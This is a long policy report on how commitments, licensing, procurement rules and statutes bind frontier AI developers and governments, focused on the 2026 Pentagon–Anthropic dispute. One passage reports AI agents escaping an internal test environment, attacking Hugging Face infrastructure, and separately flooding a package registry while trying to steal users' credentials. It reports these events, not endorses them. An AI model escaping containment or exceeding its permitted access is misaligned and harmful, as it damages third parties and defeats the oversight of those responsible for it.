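# How far voluntary commitments, licensing and procurement rules for frontier AI models bind governments and other powerful actors

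## What the rules are and who stands outside them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so a model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts three American companies clearly ahead in building such models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop them, as do Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In the United States, control comes from company pledges, government requests, purchasing contracts and a few state laws. The European Union has one large statute, the EU AI Act, and a Code of Practice that developers may choose to sign.

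Governments want to restrict frontier AI models for much the same reason they want to use them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in existing software. A hospital can use that skill to repair its own systems, a criminal can use it to break into the hospital, and an intelligence agency can use it against a foreign network. Anthropic at first limited access to Mythos, which made it a restricted model (a frontier model that its developer or a government withholds from general release). *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) cites Mythos as one reason the Trump administration gave up its hands-off approach to AI.

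On 2 June 2026 the US president signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Three days later, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, a presidential memorandum told the national security agencies to give their staff the best of these models, with the developers' help. The US government therefore sets terms for these models while also being one of their keenest customers, and much of the difficulty in binding it comes from this dual role.

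### Four kinds of control

The lightest control is the voluntary commitment. A developer makes a public promise that no law requires, and courts will not ordinarily enforce the promise itself. In May 2026 several large companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the US government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

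Licensing means that a developer needs the government's permission to release a model. It is formal when the law requires that permission. China already has a release gate for AI models, and Hogue-Spears argues in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would have to add little to that gate to control a model as capable as Mythos. Licensing is de facto when developers need approval even though no law requires it. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said publicly that it did so at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which followed the next day. Yet the June order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on frontier models does not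 authorise any mandatory licence or permit. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, calls this arrangement de facto licensing.

A procurement rule is a condition that a government sets, or accepts, when it buys something. In October 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) sent its purchasing officials guidance on AI. The guidance supports the president's directives that AI should be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Such a rule applies only to companies that want to sell to the government. Suppliers may also set conditions of their own. Most developers have a usage policy, a list of uses that customers agree to avoid, and a government that agrees to one accepts limits on how it uses the model. The Pentagon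 now tries to avoid such limits, and since January 2026 it has insisted on "any lawful use", a contract standard that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the usage policy says.

The remaining rules are statutes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is nearly identical. These are the only enforceable obligations on frontier developers in the United States, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal, and neither act lets a regulator halt a release or demand particular safety measures. Stricter bills have failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the proposals that became law were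 the modest ones that mirror what companies already do.

The legal form of a control is therefore a poor guide to its force. A request with no statute behind it delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by thirteen days, which is more than California's regulator could have done under SB 53.

### Four ways of escaping a rule

The text of a rule may exempt a powerful actor. The EU AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army can use such systems without violating the Act.

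Sometimes a rule covers the actor, or the matter it cares about, but the actor decides what the rule means. Under the June executive order, the government's early-access scheme applies to any "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The NSA is an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon and an obvious user of a model that hacks well. It may draw the line sensibly, but a developer or member of the public who disagrees cannot see the test.

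An actor can also punish whoever tries to hold it to the rule. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its usage policy's limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which allows the government to exclude the supplier from contracts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that this was unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different statute. Such punishment can work even if the supplier eventually wins, because litigation is slow and other suppliers are watching.

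The last way to avoid the rules is to get the model, or one nearly as good, from somewhere else. At a meeting in February, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. A buyer may not need a vendor at all if it uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Once a ministry has such a model on its own computers, no company can stop it from using the model as it wishes. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is open-weight, and Hogue-Spears places it near the top on tests of coding and of agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks by itself.

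The remedy depends on which of these applies. A legislature can delete an exemption or give a court the job of interpreting the rules, but neither step does much to constrain a state that can download a substitute model.

### Models that companies use before they release them

Developers, like governments, stand outside some of the rules, because many duties begin when a company releases a model, and companies use their best models internally first. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period of internal use lasts weeks or months. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

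The version of a model that a company uses in-house is often riskier than the one it releases. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to do things customers' versions can't, such as change experimental code or start training another model. They compared how four sets of rules treat internal use and traced the gaps they found to ordinary product regulation, which is based on the assumption that a firm develops a product before selling it and that the danger starts with the sale.

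SB 53 and the RAISE Act go furthest towards covering models used only in-house. Both require a public transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. But they also require large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to review those assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house. Neither act defines "extensively". The state receives the summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent means of checking them. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would prohibit developers from deploying a model unless they comply with the bill, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. The prohibition would therefore never apply to a model kept in-house, even if the developer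 broke its other duties under the bill for years.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The act refers to general-purpose models "placed on the market", which suggests release. Kwon and Casper think it probably covers most internal use too, because it also applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and a passage in its preamble treats a model built into such a system as being on the market. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers coverage of purely internal models less certain. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that has studied the question at length, said it became more urgent after several developers signed the Code of Practice.

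In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. About 1,200 AI agents were involved, some 700 of them in the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI says it never meant to release. OpenAI informed the EU's regulator, the AI Office, but according to the Institute for Law & AI's analysis, the internal model alone could not have triggered the duty to report. The duty more likely arose because the incident also involved a version of GPT-5.6, which went on public sale while the incident was under way. OpenAI did not report an earlier episode, in May, when its agents flooded a public registry of software packages and some tried to steal users' credentials.

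California's SB 53 would often not require developers to report such events either. They must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and an attack on another company's servers usually causes neither.

The same gap limits what outsiders can know about governments. The June order allows a developer to give federal agencies access to a model up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. During that time, only the company and the executive branch could know what the model can do.

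### What it means for a rule to bind

A rule binds a powerful actor to the extent that it applies to that actor, someone else can see a breach and settle disputes about whether one occurred, and the consequences of a breach are worse for the actor than complying.

Suppose a company promises to test every new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The promise binds only the company, not its customers or a government that later buys the model. Because it only requires testing before release, the company could also use an untested model internally for weeks without breaking the promise.

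The company's own staff can see a breach, but outsiders depend on what the company chooses to show them. Government testing helps less than one might expect. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to let a federal standards agency examine their major models, but the Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements gave the public no view of the testing and left out other frontier companies. The scheme that grew out of the June order is no more open. The White House finished the framework in August and has not published it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the questions outsiders could not answer.

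If someone accuses the company of testing too little, the company itself decides whether it did, since it wrote the promise and can say what it meant by "test". The June order provides no outside judge either, because its closing section states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A breach would bring bad press and perhaps some resignations and lost customers, but no penalty for breaking the promise itself. The promise therefore hardly binds the company. The company may well keep it anyway, but it would do so out of concern for its reputation or because its engineers want to know what they have built.

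A statute can make a voluntary promise enforceable while barely changing its wording. SB 53 requires large developers to make and carry out plans for managing risk, so California can now hold them to those plans, though it still sees mostly what the companies report to it.

### The events of 2026 in order

SB 53 took effect in January. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. On 27 February and 3 March the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, and on 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation. In May Google, Microsoft and others agreed to give the government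 access to their models. The president signed the executive order on 2 June and issued the national security memorandum on 5 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the government had cleared the model by 8 July. In August the White House completed its unpublished framework. The district court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

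## The case for leaving the decision to the executive

The Pentagon, the White House and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank that backed the government in court against Anthropic, hold that the government should decide how it uses the AI models it buys. In their view, a developer is free not to sell, but if it does, only the law should limit what the government does with the model. Officials developed most of this position during a dispute with Anthropic over its usage policy, so they have said much more about weapons, surveillance and contracts than about whether a developer should need permission to release a model.

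### Who answers for the use of force

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Anthropic over its terms. In February 2026 he told reporters how rules for the military are made: Congress writes a bill, the president signs it, agencies write the regulations and people comply. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quotes him as saying the Pentagon would not let any one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

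If a strike kills the wrong people, the superiors of the officer who ordered it answer to the president and Congress. Voters can remove both, but they can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June and called Memorandum 11 below, attributed public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the troops. O'Neill (2026) argued for AFPI, in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, that control of military operations can't rest with "a private permission structure".

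This argument could be right even if Anthropic is right about surveillance and weapons. Suppose another supplier's usage policy barred the Pentagon from using its model to defend a particular ally. Many people who agree with Anthropic would object, probably for the same reasons as Michael.

The argument also has support outside the administration. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments of Memorandum 11 by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says experts from both parties have long wanted humans in the chain of command to answer for military AI. But he adds that this works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he thinks the White House has shown for eighteen months that it believes executive power has no constraints.

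Michael makes a stronger case against letting companies set policy than for choosing any one of the alternatives, and his own list of who should set it includes Congress. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, accepts much of the administration's approach but thinks the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful domestic surveillance. Where Congress has passed no law on a use of AI, leaving the matter to "the law" in practice means leaving it to the executive.

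### A model that stops working in mid-operation

Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of things he could not do under Anthropic's terms. He spent about three months putting scenarios to the company. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night and only an automated laser can stop them. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. He says Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for such cases but wanted him to call each time he needed one. Anthropic has called that account "patently false".

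Michael's complaint about negotiating individual exceptions was reasonable, whoever is right about the phone call. He could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need, and a commander who discovers a missing exception during an attack has no time to negotiate. A general permission for lawful uses avoids this problem.

Michael's greater worry was that the model might stop working. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence software company that uses Anthropic's model Claude in its products, about Claude's part in the raid. Michael took the question as a hint that Anthropic might withdraw the software if it disapproved. Anthropic says it had only routine technical discussions. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael then warned Hegseth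 that a guardrail or a refusal could leave troops exposed in the next such operation, and that the Pentagon's leaders realised they had no alternative supplier. The government raised this fear in court in March. In a filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, it warned that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations".

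The evidence in the case does not support that warning. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts either. To change the model's behaviour, it would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door. The danger would be real if a supplier ran the model on its own servers, so it matters where a model runs.

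A model can also refuse a request without anyone interfering, because its developer trained it to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix this, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A missile defence crew with 90 seconds to act could not wait for a fix, as a public health agency can. Testing should catch many such refusals in advance, though probably not all.

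At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting the "kill switch" aside and asked about this unpredictability. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that the problem is common to AI models generally. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". That prospect is a better argument than the kill switch, because a supplier cannot add a restriction to a model already on the Pentagon's computers, but it can add one to the next contract or train one into the next model. A buyer that always wants the newest model has to go back to the supplier often.

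### The limits already in law

Officials also say that Anthropic's limits are unnecessary. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Pentagon had no interest in it or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A company's ban adds nothing if it only repeats the law, and if it goes further, the company is making policy that Congress chose not to make.

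Amodei answers that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy data that is on sale, and he fears that AI could combine such data into a picture of the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. When Pirate Wires put this to Michael, he replied that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does little to settle whether a government should do the same, because a government has powers over the people in the database that a software company lacks.

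The claim that existing rules suffice is stronger for surveillance than for weapons. When Michael defended the present limits in February, he said the surveillance laws had "been run through the democratic process", but for autonomous weapons he pointed to the Pentagon's own regulations. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update. The directive may be sensible, and officers may follow it carefully, but a contract that permits "any lawful use" would allow more whenever the Pentagon relaxed the directive.

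Officials also do not want to keep humans in every decision. Michael told Pirate Wires that Golden Dome, the president's planned missile shield, would need automation because nobody could identify and hit a missile from orbit in 90 seconds. Automation is much easier to justify for shooting down a missile than for choosing a human target, and by Michael's own account, Anthropic seems to have accepted it for missile defense.

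### Speed and the January strategy memo

In the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how reliably a model does what people intend. He ordered officials to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to troops within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

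Two orders near the end of the memo concern suppliers' terms. The first requires the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The second gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The memo does not specify who decides whether a disputed use is lawful, though presumably the Pentagon's own lawyers would make the initial decision.

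Hegseth acted before the deadline in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon had asked the company the previous autumn to accept "all lawful uses," and Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the two that led to the February ultimatum.

The memo is about the Pentagon's own procedures and does not cover licensing developers. The same is true of Memorandum 11, in which the president complained that "undue bureaucracy" had slowed adoption while competitors pressed ahead. But the reasoning extends easily to licensing. The Pentagon's 30 days start when a model is released to the public, so a regulator that delayed the release would also delay the military's use of it. One speaker at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in May put China 6 to 12 months behind the United States and compared the contest to the nuclear race. The Republic reported that Michael wants more autonomy for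 armed drones and underwater vehicles partly because China could build the same things. The president's June executive order also disclaims any mandatory licence.

The strength of this objection to licensing depends on how long a licence would take. If the estimate of China's lag is right, a six-month review could use up the whole American lead, while a three-week review would use up little of it. A licence for public release need not delay the Pentagon if the law lets agencies use the model during the review. The administration has also not always put speed first. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

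### What Memorandum 11 requires

Memorandum 11 applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum, and a classified annex is to follow. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that its provisions on suppliers undoubtedly came from the dispute with Anthropic.

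The central provision, on "assurance", requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the armed forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". On a narrow reading, the provision prohibits kill switches and secret updates, and Claude as the Pentagon used it would already comply. The provision could also be read to prohibit usage policies, since a supplier that can end the contract over a forbidden use has some power to prevent that use. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, takes this broader view, describing the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's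 text does not mention usage policies.

Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The requirement also covers subcontractors, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through a firm such as Palantir. One refusal does not seem to be a repeated pattern, but the memorandum sets no minimum number, and the agency decides.

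An agency that still needs such a supplier can grant it a waiver of up to one year, for instance to meet an urgent operational need or to test a model. The head of the agency must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Agencies may well need this flexibility. The NSA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos in April, weeks after the government labelled the company a security risk, according to news reports that the district court cited.

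The memorandum also bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already unlawful, and it would not cover the analysis of purchased data that worries Amodei if that analysis is legal. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls these rules some of the clearest civil liberties commitments in any American AI policy document, but points out that they come with no dedicated oversight or reporting. An agency head who keeps a disfavoured supplier must tell the White House within a month, but the memorandum sets no such deadline for reporting unlawful surveillance.

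The memorandum's last section states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. People who believe that an agency used AI to spy on them would need to sue under a statute or the Constitution. Congress can ask questions, but that may become harder. On 20 November the president ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged, as Crowell & Moring also report. That would weaken the case for leaving the decision to the executive, which rests on accountability to elected officials.

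### Why not buy elsewhere?

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. The district court treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its supplier as undisputed, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude. If the customer can leave, the supplier has no veto over military operations and is only declining some of the work. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding the relationship down through ordinary procurement.

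The administration's supporters reply that the government could not easily stop using Claude. Until shortly before the break, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, and Michael conceded that it had become "deeply embedded" in the Pentagon. The president's ban allowed six months to phase it out, and the military went on using it in the war with Iran. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes part of military systems and then reserves "a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that a supplier that can withhold or restrict critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

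This reply justifies finding more suppliers, as Michael did when he went to OpenAI, brought in Elon Musk's xAI and sought to add Google. It would also justify letting Anthropic's contract lapse, but it does not explain why Hegseth forbade every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Days earlier he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports Amodei's comment that the Pentagon was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating: "I think we are very close here." The appeals court nevertheless ruled in September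 that weighing the risks of the new technology was Hegseth's job.

Michael has a further reason for wanting the same terms from every supplier. He told an interviewer that he needed redundancy, and the Pentagon has no backup if one model fails during an operation that the other supplier's terms forbid. This is a good argument for uniform terms, however many suppliers there are. Uniform terms also change what "buying elsewhere" means, because the government no longer chooses among suppliers with different limits. A developer that wants to keep its own limits would have to give up national security work, which Thayer would say it is free to do.

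## The case for limits set by developers

Anthropic agrees with Thayer that a developer is free not to sell. It also holds that a developer may sell a model for most purposes and refuse a few, even when the customer is its own government and the refused uses are legal. Anthropic's supporters give three independent reasons: a developer knows best where its model is unreliable, surveillance law does not address what AI makes possible, and a seller may choose what it sells.

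### The negotiation up to 26 February

The Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's limits for months before it objected to them. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for commercial customers, and by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a top secret clearance with those prohibitions in place, according to the undisputed facts in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon added a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

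The Pentagon first asked for "all lawful uses" that autumn, when the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from 4 December. In the end, only the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance remained in dispute.

Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake might be. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that the law was outdated and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote in an email on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also gave a non-technical reason, telling the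 court that giving up these limits would erode its founding purpose.

Both sides argued in public while they negotiated. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the model was unsafe or insecure. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude.

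In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He repeated his offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and said Anthropic would keep its models available in the meantime on the terms it had already proposed.

### What a developer knows about its model

In his statement, Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with no human involved, may prove critical too. But he objected that the frontier models of the time were not reliable enough to run the fully autonomous ones. He says the Pentagon did not accept his offer to work with it on improving their reliability.

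People who build competing models agreed with him. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) describes a brief in which nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees wrote that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Their agreement is more persuasive because they wrote in a personal capacity and their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that employees of the two companies repeated the warning about autonomous weapons to the court in June.

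But judging whether a model is fit for a particular weapon takes knowledge of both the model and the weapon, and Anthropic neither runs the Pentagon's tests of Claude nor sees how the Pentagon uses it. The reliability argument therefore supports joint testing, or a blunt warning from the developer, at least as well as it supports a ban.

The argument also weakens as models improve. If a future version of Claude could identify enemy vehicles more accurately than a tired soldier, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse that use.

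This argument applies less well to surveillance, because most people who fear mass surveillance would fear it more if it worked perfectly. Mistakes still matter, though. American police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after relying on face recognition software that misidentified them.

### Surveillance law and purchased data

Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, give the fullest account of the gaps in the law in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The motion begins with the data that smartphones and apps produce, which brokers compile into profiles and sell to government agencies, among other buyers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires an agency to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before it demands certain data from a communications provider,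 but the act does not cover purchases from a broker.

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency has acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's phone location records, but the agency considers that decision "narrow" and says it does not address purchases.

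A purchased dataset may show the movements of thousands of phones without naming their owners. An analyst could probably identify one owner from where the phone is at night. An AI system could do this for every phone, then add each owner's web browsing and social media posts. None of these steps clearly breaks a statute, so a contract that allows "any lawful use" might permit all of them.

The executive branch may also interpret "lawful" in secret. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States. The statute covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the government had privately decided that practically all phone records were relevant. The ACLU and CDT expect similar reasoning about AI, since an agency could argue that any large dataset might contain a pattern that only a machine would find.

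This is good evidence that the law has gaps, and it undermines the Pentagon's assurance that Anthropic's limit was unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that a company should fill those gaps. Amodei himself notes that data purchases have drawn opposition from both parties in Congress. Congress could prohibit them but hasn't. A developer's limit is at best a stopgap until Congress acts, and Anthropic's would leave much of the gap open. ACLU and CDT cite reporting that the company did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. One programme under that act targets foreigners abroad but also collects the messages of Americans in contact with them. In Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026), legal fellow Maddy Batt objected that Anthropic's "meager restrictions" would permit mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States.

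### The freedom not to sell

A seller has the right to refuse whether or not its reasons are good. Jessica Tillipman, a professor of procurement law, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, it starts from the supplier's standard terms. The agency can ask for broader rights than other customers get, but the supplier has to agree and often charges more.

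The Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were other transaction agreements, which fall outside the standard purchasing regulation and contain whatever terms the parties negotiate. Anthropic therefore did nothing unusual in asking for two limits, and the Pentagon was entitled to reject them. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts this and says that if the two sides cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together".

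The free speech groups the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute went further, telling the court that Anthropic's choices about what Claude produces are a form of expression. They argued that the government therefore may not force the company to make Claude express ideas that Anthropic rejects. That claim would matter most if Hegseth carried out his threat to compel the company to supply Claude.

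Freedom to refuse is the easiest of the three arguments to accept, because even the administration's supporters accept most of it. It also achieves the least, since it would equally protect a supplier that refused to help defend an ally, and it does not protect the public if the Pentagon can buy the same thing from another supplier.

### Who supported Anthropic in court

Most of Anthropic's supporters defended its right to refuse without endorsing its limits. Newsday reported in March that 22 former senior military officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, called the government's conduct "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership". They also warned that suddenly targeting a technology embedded in military platforms could put soldiers at risk during operations. KVIA reported that a group of former judges appointed by presidents of both parties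 wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic". Hwang and Roland (2026), in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, sided with the company but acknowledged that Congress gave the Pentagon substantial power over supply chain risks.

Trade associations worried about their members' contracts. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four of them argued that technology companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding. ACT (2026), which represents app developers, said small firms lack the staff and money to replace their code or AI agents whenever a supplier loses the government's favour.

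Fewer supporters defended the limits themselves. The employees of Google and OpenAI did, and so did a group of Catholic moral theologians, who called such boundaries "caution, not defiance". Microsoft, a large military contractor and Anthropic partner, said that American AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or "start a war without human control". The second limit is much narrower than Anthropic's, since it would still let a weapon choose its own targets in a war that humans started.

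Four human rights groups supported neither side. They argued that the military's existing use of Claude is illegal, even with humans involved, because those humans have too little time to judge whether a target is lawful. If the groups are right, Anthropic's limits should have ruled out this use too.

As of 22 April, no outside party had appeared in the appeals court to support the government. This imbalance in outside support is probably due more to the severity of the punishment than to agreement with Anthropic about weapons or surveillance.

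### Unelected executives and changeable limits

Amodei answers the charge that nobody elected him by saying that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. A contractual limit differs from a supplier's judgement on each raid, because the customer knows the limit beforehand and can plan around it or decline to sign.

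This answer works only while the customer has other suppliers. If every leading developer refused the same use, a few executives would in effect have set national policy. Some employees wanted roughly that. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on 27 February that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits while the Pentagon was negotiating with their employers. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) put the number of signatures at nearly 900 by 10 March. Someone could share the signatories' fears about surveillance and still dislike having executives decide the matter.

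Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the opposite view, that a company should defer to elected officials. In a staff meeting quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*, he told employees that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". Altman still made the decision to offer the Pentagon terms based on that view.

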